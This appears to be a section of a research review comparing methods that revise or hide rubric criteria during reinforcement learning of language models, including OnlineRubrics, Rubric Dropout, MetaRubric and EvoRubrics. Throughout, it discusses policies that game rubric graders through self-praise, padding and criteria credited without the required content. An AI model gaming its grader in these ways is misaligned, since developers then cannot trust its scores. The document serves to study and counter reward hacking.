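Repairing a rubric before training removes only the faults that show up in the answers available then. Once a policy starts to optimise the rubric, it can pick up habits that none of those answers had, such as the self-praise in the instruction-following experiments. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics were one attempt to deal with this, and Chen and colleagues describe them as closing loopholes as the policy finds them. Other researchers have also added criteria during training, or changed how criteria are worded, how they are weighted or which ones are used.

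### New criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for changing the rubric with a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a detail about solubility that the user doesn't need. Both answers get full marks. The researchers want training to reward the first addition and discourage the second, which requires criteria based on what the policy writes. However, the first addition is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

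OnlineRubrics starts from human-written rubrics. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the untrained policy or the policy one step earlier. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. It is instructed to look for answers that game the rubric, and to base every criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria are added to the rubric for that step.

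Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in the training update:

**‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × W**

Here g_true is the average update under a perfect reward, g_rubric is the update under the rubric, and W is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers change when its parameters change. Adding a missing criterion lowers W, which lowers the largest possible error. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there. A criterion that rewarded the false claim about carbon dioxide would add an error that the bound doesn't include.

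The researchers had a model sort the new criteria into themes. Reproducibility was the most common, followed by practicality (8.3%) and resistance to gaming (7.7%). So only a small share directly targeted gaming, the problem that motivates the method.

In one chemistry example, the method adds 13 criteria worth 43 points to an expert's rubric with 51 positive points. Some nearly repeat the expert's items. Others reward discussing purification, production at scale and waste costs, and one rewards a concise answer. The criteria shown for the version that uses the previous step's policy are unrelated to the question, because they concern a protein's effect on neurons. This is probably a mistake in the figure, but if the method attached criteria to the wrong prompts during training, part of the reward was meaningless.

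Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday requests and, separately, on expert science questions. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from the science runs, and the other scores come from the everyday runs.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed rubrics by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
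| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics plus general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, pairs with the untrained policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, pairs with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The headline gain of up to 8 points over fixed human rubrics is on AlpacaEval without its correction for length. With the correction, the gain shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. That is still an improvement over the fixed human rubrics, which raised the uncorrected score by 16.4 points but didn't raise the corrected one. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest gain over the fixed rubrics is about four more correct answers out of 198.

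These results don't show that the criteria have to change during training. Policies one step apart behave nearly the same way, so if the method worked mainly by detecting what training had changed, comparing answers with the untrained policy's should have worked clearly better than comparing them with the previous step's, but it didn't. The new criteria may help because o3-mini is given 16 answers to each prompt, and a rubric writer could be given that many before training. The run with single answers can't confirm or rule this out, because it changed two things at once by using only the untrained policy's answers and examining them one at a time.

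### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* hides a random share of the criteria at each step, without changing the rubric's text, and computes the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria. The method is named after dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

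Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and the method hides three at random at each step. A policy could add a stock closing line that meets one criterion, or three facts that each meet one of the others. The closing line gets no reward in half of the steps, while the facts get no reward only when all three of their criteria are hidden, which happens in 1 step in 20. Training therefore reinforces a habit that meets one criterion less consistently than a broad improvement.

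Less consistent doesn't mean weaker on average. Hiding criteria shrinks every answer's expected lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely undoes that. What changes is the noise:

**variance of an answer's lead = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²**

Here f is the share of criteria hidden, w is a criterion's weight, and δ is the difference between the answer's mark on that criterion and the group's average mark. The variance is largest when the answer's lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. Their caution is justified because noise tends to average out over many steps, while the closing line keeps its average gain. A padded answer that meets more criteria of every kind also looks like a broad improvement, so there is little reason to expect the method to reduce padding.

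Hiding criteria at random has less effect when a rubric repeats itself. In one printed rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an injury in small children, three of the 16 criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after a certain age. If the method hides eight criteria at random, at least one of those three stays in use 90% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides whole groups instead of individual criteria.

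### What dropout changed

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, and both the training grader and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers.

They track the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two graders' scores, and the overclaim share, which is the share of criteria that the training grader credits but the stronger grader rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, the overclaim share includes criteria that the training grader had long been crediting by mistake.

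The researchers look for a stronger grader's score falling while the training grader's score rises. The size of the gap between the two scores at one moment isn't very informative, since one grader may simply be stricter. A constant difference in strictness can't make the scores move in opposite directions, though the researchers acknowledge that a difference that varies with the style of the answers could.

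The table compares ordinary training with training that hides about half of the criteria. The figures are percentages averaged over steps 400 to 600, and the training reward uses the full rubric.

| Policy and subject | Stronger grader's score | Gap | Overclaim share | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 | 40.4 → 37.2 | 98.0 → 97.6 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 | 37.3 → 29.5 | 94.8 → 95.7 |
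| 4B, medicine | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 | 47.1 → 41.2 | 96.9 → 96.8 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 46.7 → 43.4 | 96.2 → 96.8 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 | 57.6 → 55.3 | 97.2 → 96.6 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 | 48.3 → 44.1 | 92.7 → 92.2 |

Dropout lowered training reward by at most 0.6 points. This is only weak evidence that dropout is harmless, because every policy scored above 92% with the training grader, which left little room for a difference to show.

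Dropout mostly slows the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and fell to about 46 by step 600. With half of the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8 and fell to about 53. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better policy than 600 steps with dropout, but a developer needs a trustworthy grader to find the peak.

The medical gains may be just variation between runs. The researchers repeated the dropout run in only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The policy trained without dropout scored 23.2, so the 3-point gain in the table did not appear in the second run. Block Dropout's reported 2.8-point advantage over ordinary dropout in this setting may also be variation between runs. It comes from the second pair of runs (25.9 against 23.1), and in the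 first pair Block Dropout scored lower (25.1 against 26.2).

The science result for the 8-billion-parameter model is more convincing, because hiding 30% of the criteria raised the score by 6.4 points and hiding 50% by 7.0. The researchers tried hiding 60% only in medicine, where the score ended half a point below ordinary training. They had expected the method to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

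### Clearer wording and new weights

*MetaRubric* deals with criteria that a grader credits even when the required content is missing. In one test, GPT-5.5 deleted from each of 1,000 answers the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the graders still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. If GPT-5.5 left some of the required content in, the graders would look worse than they are, but the results suggest that many of their verdicts barely depend on that content.

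Loose wording is one reason a grader may credit answers that miss the point of a criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" may be meant to check that the answer asks where the patient lives, but a grader may credit an answer that only mentions regional differences. The method therefore pauses training at intervals and uses the policy's recent answers to find such wording. GPT-5.4-mini proposes a clearer version, which the method adopts only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer finds that it preserves the original requirement. The method also raises the weight of groups of criteria that the policy often fails, by at most a fifth.

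GPT-5.4-mini supplies the reference verdicts, does the review and grades the answers during training, all in separate calls. If it consistently misreads a criterion, the misreading could still pass every check.

The grading is stricter too. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of these three scores counts. Another score, for how well the evidence supports the answer as a whole, caps the reward. This cap could penalise a false claim that no criterion mentions, like the one in the long bicarbonate answer, if the grader notices it.

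MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons across three small model families. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without revising the rubric. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers, MetaRubric led ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points and the best of the other algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8.

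Two further experiments test whether changing the rubric matters. Freezing its wording and weights but keeping the rest of the method lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO. A new policy trained on the final, fully revised rubric scored only 9.0, achieving 5% of the method's gain. The researchers take this as a sign that the sequence of revisions matters, because criteria refined to address a policy's late errors may work poorly at the start of training.

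That is possible, but the final rubric also did worse than the physicians' original one did under ordinary GRPO, although the revisions weren't supposed to change any requirement. Some revisions may have made the rubric worse, or the scores may vary a lot between runs, which can't be checked because the researchers ran each setting once.

### A rubric writer that trains alongside the policy

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer as well as the policy. Both use the same Qwen3 model, each with its own set of added weights. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer writes four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 grades every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

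The rubric writer gets its own reward for criteria that spread out the answers' scores and cover different topics. A list of trivial formatting rules could do both, so the reward has two other parts based on the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. One measures how closely a new rubric resembles the physicians' rubric. The other measures how much the policy's answers improve, judged by the physicians' criteria, when the policy revises them using the new rubric.

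| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | Medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, rerun | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench-Hard but scored well below the untrained model on the other two tests. Ding and colleagues call the HealthBench-Hard result a meaningful gain from self-supervision. The results also suggest that a rubric writer without an outside standard drifts towards criteria that suit its training questions.

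The advantage was smaller with Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.3 on HealthBench-Hard with EvoRubrics and 38.3 with physicians' fixed rubrics. Training with EvoRubrics took 78% longer than with the fixed rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the final tests, so their results can't show whether the policy learned to exploit that grader.

Some of the improvement may come from something other than changing the rubric. The rubric writer is instructed to include roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which most model-written rubrics don't do, and averaging over four rubrics reduces the effect of faults in any one. Those faults can be serious. One rubric printed from the training run deducts 6 points from an answer about severe throat swelling for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care.

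Ding and colleagues' rerun of OnlineRubrics did very badly with the 4-billion-parameter policy but came close to the fixed rubrics with the larger one (37.7 against 38.3). They let new criteria pile up over training, whereas the original algorithm builds a new list at each step, so the rerun is a doubtful test of the original method. It does suggest that adding criteria without ever removing any is risky.

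### Omissions that survive the changes

A model that adds criteria may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the first ones. Rezaei and colleagues reply that models find new criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by looking at one, and their scores are consistent with this. But a comparison only reveals differences, so if both answers to the savings question in RubricBench assume an interest rate, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about asking for the rate.

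Ding and colleagues tested this more directly by trying their trained rubric writers on RubricBench. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.9% with the 4-billion-parameter writer and from 50.0% to 52.4% with the larger one. Their grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, had reached 84.9% with the annotators' rubrics in the original study, so training the writer alongside the policy closed very little of the gap. Ding and colleagues also warn that building the writer and the policy from one model may amplify their shared biases.

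MetaRubric's revisions can't fill a gap in the rubric because they aren't allowed to add requirements. Dropout only hides existing criteria, so it doesn't address the gaps described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if the full rubric doesn't penalize a false claim about an unrelated drug, no selection of its criteria will.

Dropout is designed to leave the rubric as written, because writing new criteria takes effort. The best evidence that this can still help comes from tests on criteria outside the training rubrics. At step 600, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy met 44.0% of the criteria about the user's context with half of the rubric hidden, compared with 31.3% without dropout. However, the science policy met only 0.5% of the criteria about citations either way. *RubricArmor* presents repairs made beforehand as a complement to dropout, which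 makes sense because the two methods address different faults.

### Scores from a moving rubric

When the rubric changes, the same answer can get a different score. An answer that meets 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria scores 0.8. If a model then adds five criteria and the answer meets one of them, its score falls to 0.6. A falling reward might therefore mean that the policy got worse or only that the rubric got harder.

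GRPO can still work when the rubric changes, as long as all the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, which is why dropout selects criteria once per group. MetaRubric, however, pairs each prompt with a copy in which one fact differs and puts the answers to both in a single group, even though each version has its own rubric. If one rubric is harder to satisfy, the answers to that version score below the group's average whatever their quality.

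Developers need a fixed rubric to compare policies from different stages of training. Rezaei and colleagues test their policies on held-out prompts using human-written rubrics, without any of the new criteria. With dropout, the grader marks the whole rubric in one call, so the full score is available without another call. But scores from a fixed rubric don't reflect anything it omits, and they include the training grader's errors if that grader applies it. In the dropout experiments, the full-rubric reward stayed above 92% late in training, while the stronger grader's scores had fallen well below their peaks.
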